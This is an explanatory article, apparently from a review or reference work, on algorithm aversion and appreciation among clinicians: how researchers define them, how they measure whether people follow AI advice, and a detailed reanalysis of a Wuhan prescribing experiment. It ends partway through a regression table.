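# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation in clinical decisions: who follows AI advice

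## What do algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation mean?

Roughly, people show algorithm aversion when they give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more weight for that reason. In clinical decisions, AI advice means a diagnosis, treatment or risk estimate that an AI system offers to the person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a patient's record and picks a drug, but an AI system working from the same record recommends a different one. The doctor must decide whether to switch, usually without knowing which drug would be better for the patient, and may show either aversion or appreciation in doing so.

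Psychologists coined the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" in experiments with students and online workers, and others later applied them to medicine. The worry behind the terms is older and started with clinicians.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which a trained professional combines the information by judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. He reviewed 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that simple linear models, which only add up weighted pieces of information, beat experts even at clinical diagnosis. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found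 that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of how experienced the human judges were.

Many clinicians disliked this finding. Swofford and Champod (2021) retell the story as a warning to forensic science in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Fellow clinicians accused Meehl of stirring up a needless controversy, and thirty years later he was still asking why clinicians ignored such a well-supported finding. Grove and Meehl eventually suggested several reasons, including fear of losing work, clinicians' sense of their own worth and a belief that formulas dehumanise patients, but they mostly blamed poor scientific training.

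These were only plausible guesses. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the evidence for distrust consisted of anecdotes about how experts received the research, and that decades passed before anyone tested whether people distrusted algorithms. The first tests gave conflicting results. In one, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In another, people working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer system had produced it.

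### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which examined when people reject a forecaster that is better than they are. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They used eight pieces of information about real business school applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well each student performed relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

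Participants were randomly assigned to groups. In the first stage, which a control group skipped, they went through 15 practice forecasts and saw the true outcome after each. Depending on their group, they saw how the model did, how they did themselves, or both. Everyone then faced ten paid forecasts, worth a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. Before making them, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

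The model was the better choice for every group, since its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' own. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had just seen it outperform them. The same drop appeared when participants ranked US states by airline traffic, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. In the smaller of the two airline studies, however, the drop was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better.

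Confidence ratings help to explain the pattern. In the first study, participants who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen it perform gave about 2.6. Participants' confidence in themselves did not reliably fall after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

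The experiment differs from the case of the doctor with the two drugs in two ways. The effect depends on people seeing the algorithm's errors, and a doctor may never learn that a particular recommendation was wrong. Participants also had to use the algorithm for all ten forecasts or none, whereas the doctor can take its advice for one patient and not the next. That freedom probably makes the doctor more willing to use the advice. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

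### The opposite result

Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true figure was 164), and guessed again. Those who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Similar gaps appeared when participants forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. When they invited 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, the researchers on average predicted aversion.

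The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 studies, too, participants who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. So some of what looks like dislike of algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement, which would also make people resist a colleague's advice.

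Logg and colleagues found no algorithm appreciation among 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the 301 online participants in the comparison group. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla's car deliveries passing a threshold, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union. The lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but the lay participants were more accurate with advice from the algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate.

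That conclusion needs some care because the accuracy comparison rests on three questions, and the advice on the cyber question was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened. The professionals also resisted advice in general, not just advice from algorithms.

The idea comes from these experiments, but they aren't evidence about medicine. The algorithms were simple formulas and averages, and participants risked little beyond a small bonus or a raffle ticket. We need experiments with doctors to learn whether they respond to a source label in the same way.

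### Competing definitions

Researchers often define algorithm aversion differently. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected two dozen published definitions and found that only some require people to be able to recognise that the algorithm is better. Filiz and colleagues think a definition should require this. In their experiment, students chose who should carry out a service. For reading MRI scans, for example, they could choose a computer program that succeeds 70% of the time or doctors who succeed 60% of the time. The students knew both rates and earned four euros if the service succeeded, so Filiz and colleagues count every choice of the doctors as aversion.

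Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, write that the field lacks a shared understanding of either term. They define aversion more broadly, as a preference for humans over algorithms in decision-making, without requiring the algorithm to be better. A third usage, which fits Logg and colleagues' method, is based on how much weight people give to identical advice under different labels. Whether the doctor who keeps the first drug counts as averse depends on which definition a researcher uses.

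| Meaning of algorithm aversion | When keeping the first drug counts as aversion |
|---|---|
| Avoiding an algorithm that one knows to be better (Filiz and colleagues) | The doctor knew that the AI picks the better drug more often |
| Preferring humans to algorithms in general (Jussupow and colleagues) | The doctor kept the drug out of a preference for human judgement, whatever the AI's record |
| Giving identical advice less weight when it comes from an algorithm (the comparison in Logg and colleagues) | The doctor would have changed the drug had a colleague recommended it |

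If the doctor has seen no figures on the AI's accuracy and dismisses colleagues' advice just as readily, then by keeping the drug the doctor is neither avoiding an algorithm known to be better nor giving its advice less weight than the same advice from a person. If the doctor keeps the drug even after seeing a sound study in which the AI chose better than doctors do, the decision counts as algorithm aversion under the strict definition. A test that compares identical advice under different source labels would still show no aversion, because the doctor discounts human advice equally. The national security professionals are a real example of people who are cited as experts averse to algorithms but who discounted human advice too.

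Whether a study finds aversion can also depend on what it measures. Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *What influences algorithmic decision-making?*, allow for reluctance that people are not conscious of, which may not show up in their decisions. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, had 46 laypeople look for fractures in X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or from other participants. The laypeople agreed with both sources about equally often, but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the delay as algorithm aversion in the form of extra caution, which the decisions alone would not have shown.

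### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is the attitude of expecting the AI's advice to be good, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the advice determine or change one's decision. A doctor may trust the system and still keep their original prescription, or doubt it and follow its advice because the clinic is busy. Not all researchers use the terms this way. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty, so a finding about trust in that literature may be about what people did.

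More reliance is not always better, since the advice may be wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Irlenbusch instead defines both by the evidence people had at the time. Under-reliance is then rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance is following AI despite evidence that it is unreliable. A doctor who follows an excellent system on the rare patient for whom it is wrong has over-relied by the first definition but not by Irlenbusch's.

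People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on the algorithm too little. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, some participants received advice from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates, and others received one person's estimate. Participants moved their own estimates 34% of the way towards the algorithm's and 24% of the way towards the single person's. The researchers judged that participants should have adopted the algorithm's average outright.

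Confidence is how sure people are of their own judgement, and overconfidence is believing they perform better than they do. A doctor who is 90% sure of each diagnosis and right nine times in ten is confident without being overconfident. People's confidence in themselves can affect how much they rely on an algorithm even when their trust in it stays the same. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often.

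The expertise that matters for advice is task expertise, meaning skill at the particular task. Seniority and general training do not guarantee it. A career in national security, for example, does not obviously help someone guess a stranger's weight, and a senior physician may have little practice with the kind of scan on which an AI is offering advice.

### What the reviews say about causes

In *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020) sorted the proposed causes of algorithm aversion in 61 articles from 1950 to 2018 into five themes. People's expectations and expertise affect how they see an algorithm. They want to keep control of the decision. They may have little incentive to use the algorithm, and the way it works may not fit how they think. People and algorithms may also not share a standard for what makes a decision good,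 a theme the review calls "divergent rationalities". The review treats these causes as interdependent, without naming a main one, and calls for better theory to connect them.

Later reviews have moved away from the idea of a general aversion. According to MIT Sloan, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, found that people favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research, puts average resistance at about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small, and argues that this resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it. These results are mostly about laypeople, whose reasons for preferring a human may be those of a patient rather than a doctor.

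In a June 2026 survey, Irlenbusch also rejects the idea that people are generally averse to algorithms or generally appreciative of them. The survey attributes the underuse of good systems to opacity, concerns about autonomy, distrust of the institutions that deploy them, and overconfidence. In one hiring experiment, managers held on to decisions because they overrated their own recruiting skill, and they delegated more after feedback on their errors. Some evidence suggests that "algorithm aversion" is the wrong name for this underuse. In work by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better, which looks like reluctance to delegate to anyone. Allen and Choudhury found more aversion among experienced workers, who felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Irlenbusch thinks this may be a rational response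 for people who must answer for a system they neither control nor fully understand. Allen and Choudhury did not study doctors, but a doctor who signs a prescription is in a similar position.

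## How do researchers measure whether someone followed AI advice?

When a doctor prescribes the drug that an AI recommended, researchers cannot tell from the prescription alone whether the advice changed the doctor's mind or the doctor already meant to prescribe that drug. They need to estimate what the doctor would have done without the advice. They can ask the doctor for a decision before showing the advice, or they can compare doctors who see the advice with doctors who do not.

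### One-step and two-step designs

In a two-step design, the clinician reads the case and makes a first choice, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final choice. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and used it to study advice between people before anyone applied it to AI. In a one-step design, the clinician sees the advice from the start and chooses once.

In a one-step design, researchers don't record the clinician's choice before the AI gives its advice. If the final choice matches the advice, they cannot tell whether the clinician changed their mind or had already made that choice and kept it, which is called an affirmation. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of physicians working with a language model, used this design for some physicians, who could use the model from the outset. The others wrote down their own answers before receiving the model's second opinion,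 so only their records could show a change of mind.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, so at least two used both. The review left out papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the two-step design is probably less common in the field as a whole.

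A drawback of the two-step design is that committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image (one-step), and eight recorded their own diagnoses first (two-step). The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. The gap was wider for findings the AI had flagged as present, of which the one-step group reported 71% and the two-step group 65%.

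The size of that gap is uncertain because the groups had only eleven and eight members. It could arise because radiologists who have already decided don't want to reconsider, or because those who see the AI's answer first look less hard for their own. In either case, a two-step experiment will tend to understate how much the same advice would sway clinicians who see it immediately.

### Three rates from the same decisions

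In an invented example, a clinician decides 100 cases in a two-step experiment. The clinician's first choice matches the AI's advice in 60 cases, and the clinician keeps it in all of them. In the other 40, the clinician first disagrees with the AI but switches to its choice in 20. There are at least three ways to express how often this clinician followed the AI.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
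|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final choices that match the advice, by all decisions: (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
| Switch rate | Choices changed to the advice, by all decisions: 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Disagreement switch rate | Choices changed to the advice, by decisions in which the first choice differed: 20 / 40 | 50% |

The agreement rate depends heavily on how often the clinician and the AI independently reach the same answer. A clinician whose first choice matched the AI's in 80 of 100 cases would score 80% without ever switching. The switch rate counts only the cases where the clinician changed to the AI's answer, but divides by all cases, including those where they already agreed. A clinician who initially agrees with the AI in 90 of 100 cases therefore cannot score above 10%. This makes the switch rate a poor way to compare clinicians or groups whose initial agreement with the AI differs.

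The disagreement switch rate removes this problem and is usually the best of the three for measuring how someone responds when an AI contradicts them. But a clinician who seldom disagrees with the AI may do so only when very sure, and a low switch rate would then reflect the kind of case as much as the clinician.

For the radiologists in the two-step group, the rates were far apart. Their agreement rate was 89%, but they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers. Of those changes, 65 were towards the AI, which gives a switch rate of about 0.6% and a disagreement switch rate of about 5%. The high agreement rate is also weak evidence that they followed the AI, because the AI flagged only 11% of findings as present and the form's default answer was "no". A radiologist who never touched the form would also have agreed with the AI 89% of the time.

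Papers use different names for these rates, and can calculate rates with the same name differently. Raees and Papangelis describe the "switch fraction" as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it only over decisions where the person initially disagreed with the advice. The invented clinician's switch fraction would be 20% by the first definition and 50% by the second. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) report adoption of AI advice both with and without counting affirmations as following it.

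It also matters whether a measure counts only changes towards the AI's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. A changed dose isn't necessarily closer to the suggested one, so 46% may not be the share of trials in which physicians followed the AI.

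### Did the clinician switch in the right cases?

None of these rates depends on whether the advice was correct. To measure that, researchers need cases with a known right answer, so they can sort the disagreements by whether the clinician or the advice was right. Suppose the invented clinician's 40 disagreements divide as follows.

| Who was right | Cases | Switched to the AI | Kept the first choice | Correct in the end |
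|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 25 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When a clinician and an AI disagree, both can be wrong only if there are three or more possible answers. If they disagree about whether a tumour is benign or malignant, one of them must be right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for data like these. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, here 16 of 25 cases (64%). Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept the first choice when it was right and the AI was wrong, here 8 of 10 cases (80%). Both measures leave out affirmations, in which the first choice, the advice and the final choice are all the same, because it is impossible to tell whether the person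 relied on the AI or on themselves. They also leave out the five cases in which neither the person nor the AI was right.

The two measures have to be read together, because someone who always switches scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. If people switch without any sense of who is right, their two scores add up to roughly 100%. For example, a person who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score about 50% on both. The invented clinician's scores add up to 144%, which means that the clinician could partly tell good advice from bad.

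Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. They switched in 30% of the cases where switching helped and 28% of those where it hurt, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. This suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that they could. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI did somewhat better, at 39% and 69%. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for dermatologists.

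An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 papers, uses only the final choice. Over-reliance is the share of all wrong advice that the person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of all correct advice that the person rejects. Both measures include affirmations. For example, suppose that 55 of the invented clinician's 60 affirmations were correct and five were wrong.

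The AI was wrong in 20 cases, and the clinician's final answer agreed with it in nine of them, so over-reliance is 45%. But in five of those nine, the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. In the ten cases where the clinician started out right and the AI was wrong, the advice misled the clinician twice, or 20% of the time. Under-reliance rises when it is measured this way. The clinician rejected nine of the AI's 80 correct answers, which is 11%, but nine of the 25 that would have corrected a mistake, which is 36%. This clinician therefore looks too willing to follow the AI when affirmations are counted, and too reluctant when they are excluded.

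### When following pays

The same cases show whether the clinician would have done better by following the AI more often. The first choices were correct in 65 of the 100 cases, including the 55 correct affirmations.

| What the clinician does in the 40 disagreements | Correct out of 100 | Gain over the first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every first choice | 65 | 0 |
| Switches in 20, as above | 79 | 14 |
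| Always follows the AI | 80 | 15 |
| Picks whoever is right each time | 90 | 25 |

The clinician gained 16 correct answers by switching and lost two, for a net gain of 14. Always following the AI would have gained 25 and lost ten, for a net gain of 15. The clinician could partly tell good advice from bad, but still ended up with one fewer correct answer than if they had always followed the AI.

Following the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is right more often than the clinician in cases where they disagree. Affirmations don't affect the comparison, because both give the same answer. The AI's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to follow it. In the example, the AI is right in 80% of all cases but in only 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 63%. It is still worth following, because the clinician is right in only ten of those 40. By contrast, a clinician who is right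 95% of the time would become less accurate by always following an AI that is right 90% of the time on the same cases.

The benchmark applies to any recognisable group of disagreements as well as to the full set. For example, an AI might do better than doctors on most patients but worse on those whose records are incomplete. Schemmer and colleagues make this point by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If the AI's errors have no detectable pattern, a person should always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. If there is a pattern, deciding case by case whether to follow the AI can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when it achieves this. The invented clinician, with 79 correct against the AI's 80, narrowly fails that standard.

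Experiments can distort this benchmark. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI with 86% accuracy but chose hotel reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough errors to study. Always following the AI would have given 50% correct answers, while participants without explanations got 55.5% right by themselves. Reluctance to switch to the AI's answer therefore reduced participants' accuracy less than it would for users of the same system outside the experiment.

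Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to find out why someone gets fewer answers right than they could have. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, which is the disagreement switch rate. They then calculate the best result anyone could achieve by switching exactly that often. The invented clinician switched 20 times and got 79 answers right, while perfect selection would have given 90. If all 20 switches had fallen among the 25 cases in which only the AI was right, the clinician would have got 85 right. Of the 11 missing correct answers, six therefore come from switching in the wrong cases and five from switching too rarely.

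The two problems may need different remedies. Someone who switches too rarely may not know how accurate the AI is, and figures on its past performance could help. Someone who switches in the wrong cases may need better information about each case, or more reason to think about it. Clinicians can't select perfectly because they don't know who is right, so Guo and colleagues use the best selection that the available information allows as their benchmark. They also measure losses in payoffs, which could give more weight to a missed cancer than to an unnecessary biopsy, whereas the count of correct answers in the example treats all errors as equally bad.

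Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often, across all disagreements, than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. Like Irlenbusch, they do not count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance.

### Weight of advice

Clinicians also estimate quantities, such as a dose or the probability of cancer. They can then move part of the way towards the advice, and a simple count of switches would miss this. The usual measure for such judgements is the weight of advice:

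weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a GP first puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 20% and settles on 14%, the GP has moved 4 of the 10 percentage points towards the algorithm, so the weight of advice is 0.4. The value is zero if the GP ignores the advice, one if the GP adopts it fully, and negative if the GP moves away from it. The shifts of 45% and 30% that Logg and colleagues found when people guessed a stranger's weight are averages of this measure.

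Researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 as a reference point. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, explain that averaging the two estimates is the most accurate policy when the adviser is picked at random from the same population as the person judging. They found that GPs using a cancer risk calculator gave about equal weight to their own estimates and the calculator's, which is more weight than people usually give to advice. Equal weight may still be too little, because the calculator was derived from the records of 2.5 million patients and so isn't equivalent to a randomly chosen colleague. The more accurate it is relative to the GP, the more weight the GP should give it.

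When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined and the case drops out of the data. When the two are close, the weight can be extreme. For example, a GP who moves from 19% to 22% after seeing an estimate of 20% gets a weight of three. Researchers therefore cap the weight, usually at one. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, capped it at five to allow for people whose final answer is more confident than the advice. Averages from studies with different caps are not strictly comparable.

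Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.4 could come from clinicians who all move 40% of the way towards the advice, or from a group in which 40% adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore looked separately at whether people move at all and how far they then go. In their experiments with online workers, the source label mainly affected whether people moved. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.44, but the weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

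Weight of advice doesn't show whether a decision changed. A GP who raises their estimate from 1% to 2% after seeing an estimate of 3% has moved halfway to the advice, but may still see no reason to refer the patient.

### Comparing clinicians with and without advice

Researchers can avoid asking for a first choice by showing the advice to only a random half of the clinicians. The effect of the advice is the difference in how often the two halves choose the advised option. If clinicians like the invented one took part, 60% of choices would match the AI's without advice and 80% with it. The rise of 20 percentage points equals the switch rate. Dividing it by the 40% of choices that would otherwise have differed from the AI's gives the disagreement switch rate, 50%. The two methods give the same figures only if stating a first choice has no effect on the final one and nobody abandons an answer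 because the AI shares it. Such reversals seem to be rare, as they made up only five of the 70 changes that Fogliato and colleagues recorded.

This method doesn't change how clinicians normally work, but it gives results only for groups. Researchers can't tell which clinicians changed their minds, so it is harder to link following advice to a person's trust or confidence.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. For the same patients, some doctors saw an AI's suggested doses and others saw no advice. Fluid doses from doctors who saw the AI's suggestion differed from those of doctors without advice by an average of 90 ml an hour, counting shifts in either direction. When doctors saw colleagues' doses instead,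 the difference was 70 ml and not statistically significant, so much of the 90 ml is probably ordinary variation between doctors. To compare individual doctors, the researchers measured how far each doctor's dose was from the AI's, but this doesn't separate doctors who followed the AI from those who would have prescribed that dose anyway.

Fogliato and colleagues used another way to detect influence that doesn't require a first choice. Their AI showed a red triangle beside a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should be about equally visible on the X-ray, so if radiologists reported those above it much more often, the triangle was probably the cause. One-step radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Two-step radiologists reported 25% and 40%.

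### What an affirmation may still do

Measures that leave out affirmations treat them as cases where the AI had no effect. An affirmation does not change the clinician's choice, but it may change what the clinician does next. A doctor who sees that an AI agrees may feel surer of the diagnosis and order fewer tests or stop considering alternatives. This would save time when both are right, but it could remove the last chance of catching the mistake when both are wrong.

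The evidence for such effects is mostly indirect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians who received diagnostic advice, suggests that being given a diagnosis may lead them to look for features that confirm it, but did not test this possible explanation of its results. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, one-step radiologists were more likely than two-step radiologists to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Perhaps they saw no need for one when they agreed with it. However, the radiologists were only indicating what they would do in practice, and they wanted a second opinion on just 1% of findings.

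Confidence is easier to study, because a two-step experiment can record it before and after the advice. Schemmer and colleagues found that it rose slightly on average, but they did not separate cases where the AI agreed with the person from cases where it disagreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment that also collects both ratings. Comparing the ratings only in cases where the AI agreed would show whether agreement makes people more confident. Splitting those cases by whether the shared answer was correct would show whether this happens even when both are wrong.

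## Who looks averse to AI when agreement is left out of the count?

In the prescribing experiment by Wang and colleagues, medical students in Wuhan followed an AI's advice in 97% of their decisions if affirmations, where the student had already picked the AI's drug, count as following it, and in 48% if they don't. The choice of measure also affects which students look averse to AI. Students who were good at the task followed the advice about as often as weaker students when affirmations count, but seem to have followed it much less when they are left out. Most of that gap probably arises because the good students had more often picked the AI's drug before they saw its advice.

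### The prescribing task

The researchers, economists at Wuhan University, recruited 120 students, about 21 years old on average, from a medical school attached to a hospital. Each student began with ten practice questions and earned one yuan for every correct answer. The students then guessed how many they had got right and earned another three yuan if they were exactly right. The researchers used the practice score as their measure of ability and the guess as their measure of confidence.

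The main task had 20 questions from the question bank for China's medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs. In one, a 54-year-old woman with a history of an overactive thyroid has chest discomfort and a heart rate of 160, and the options are five heart drugs. Students could choose one drug or two. Because they knew that only one was correct, Wang and colleagues counted any second drug as overtreatment, the main subject of their paper.

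Students made a first choice, read a recommendation and a short explanation that the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4, and then chose again. The instructions gave the AI's average accuracy as 73.93%. Students learned which answers were correct only at the end, so while choosing they did not get the feedback on the AI's mistakes that put off participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The computer randomly selected whether each session would be paid for the first choices or the second, which gave students a reason to take both seriously.

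The researchers assigned 40 students to each of three pay schemes. To represent the patient's interest, they also donated to a charity for children with cancer, and the donation depended on the answer in the same way under all three schemes.

| Answer | Flat pay | Progressive pay | Regressive pay | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct drug alone | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 6 yuan | 8 yuan |
| The correct drug and a wrong one | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 4.5 yuan | 6 yuan |
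| One wrong drug | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 1.5 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Two wrong drugs | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 0 yuan | 0 yuan |

Progressive pay rewards a doctor for prescribing more. Regressive pay rises and falls with the patient's benefit, and flat pay gives the student no financial reason to be right.

The advice helped under all three schemes. The share of answers that included the correct drug rose from 56.3% to 77.3% under flat pay, from 67.3% to 82.5% under progressive pay and from 66.1% to 77.5% under regressive pay. The share of answers with two drugs fell from 36% to 23% overall.

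The donations roughly indicate how closely students should have followed the AI. If it was as accurate on these questions as on the whole question bank, a student who always copied it would have earned the charity about 6.4 yuan per question. The students' first choices earned an average of 4.9 to 5.5 yuan, depending on the pay scheme, and their second choices 6.1 to 6.5. So most students had good reason to take the advice, and with it they did about as well for patients as the AI would have alone.

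### Two measures of adoption

Wang and colleagues use two measures of how often students adopted the AI's advice. The main measure counts a decision as following the AI unless the student's second choice still left out the AI's drug. The adjusted measure counts only decisions in which the student changed the answer towards the advice. Every decision falls into one of four sequences.

| First choice | Second choice | Share of decisions | Main measure | Adjusted measure |
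|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included the AI's drug | Still included it, with no move towards the advice | 48.5% | Followed | Did not follow |
| The AI's drug and another | The AI's drug alone | 13.8% | Followed | Followed |
| Left out the AI's drug | Included it | 34.3% | Followed | Followed |
| Left out the AI's drug | Still left it out | 3.5% | Did not follow | Did not follow |

The first three rows add up to about 97% adoption on the main measure, which is an agreement rate. The second and third rows alone add up to 48% on the adjusted measure, which is a switch rate. The 48% is a share of decisions, although the paper's abstract describes it as about half of the participants changing their decisions. Nearly every student may have changed some answers.

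Wang and colleagues don't report how often students gave way when the AI contradicted them, but this can be calculated from the shares in the table. The AI's drug was missing from 37.8% of first choices (34.3% plus 3.5%). Students then added it or switched to it in 34.3% of all decisions, which gives a disagreement switch rate of about 91% (34.3/37.8). They rejected the AI's drug outright in only 3.5% of decisions, though the 48% figure alone could suggest that they turned down half of the advice.

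The 91% is a generous figure because students could choose two drugs. A student who first chose drug B, then kept it and added the AI's recommendation, drug A, counts as following the advice. A student who chose A and C from the start and kept both counts as agreeing with the AI, although it recommended only A.

A stricter calculation would count every first answer other than A alone as a disagreement. Students moved towards the advice in between 65% and 93% of those cases, which is well above 48% even at the low end. The exact figure depends on how often they kept A together with another drug. The paper does not report this, but it can't have happened in more than 23% of decisions, because only 23% of final answers contained two drugs.

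Following the AI this often leads to mistakes. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the questions in the bank, yet only 3.5% of final answers left out the drug it recommended. If it was wrong equally often in the experiment, students' final answers must have included its drug at least 87% of the time when it was wrong. Some students had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, so the advice did not cause all of these errors.

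### Which students followed the advice?

Wang and colleagues ran regressions on all 2,400 decisions to estimate how each characteristic relates to following the advice, holding the others constant. The table converts their estimates into percentage points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

The last column is the main estimate minus the adjusted one, a further calculation from their figures. It shows how the share of affirmations changes, because every decision that counts as following on the main measure either also counts on the adjusted measure or is an affirmation. Affirmations here include answers in which the student kept the AI's drug alongside another.

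| Characteristic | Main measure | Adjusted measure | Affirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more practice question right | −0.3 | −4.7* | +4.4 |
| One more practice question believed right | −0.4 | −2.3* | +1.9 |
| One more year of study | −0.5 | −6.2* | +5.7 |
| Surgery instead of internal medicine | −3.6* | −8.3 | +4.7 |
| One more point of trust in AI | +0.5 | +8.6* | −8.1 |
| Progressive instead of flat pay | +3.2* | +4.6 | −1.4 |
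| Regressive instead of flat pay | +1.2 | −1.9 | +3.1 |

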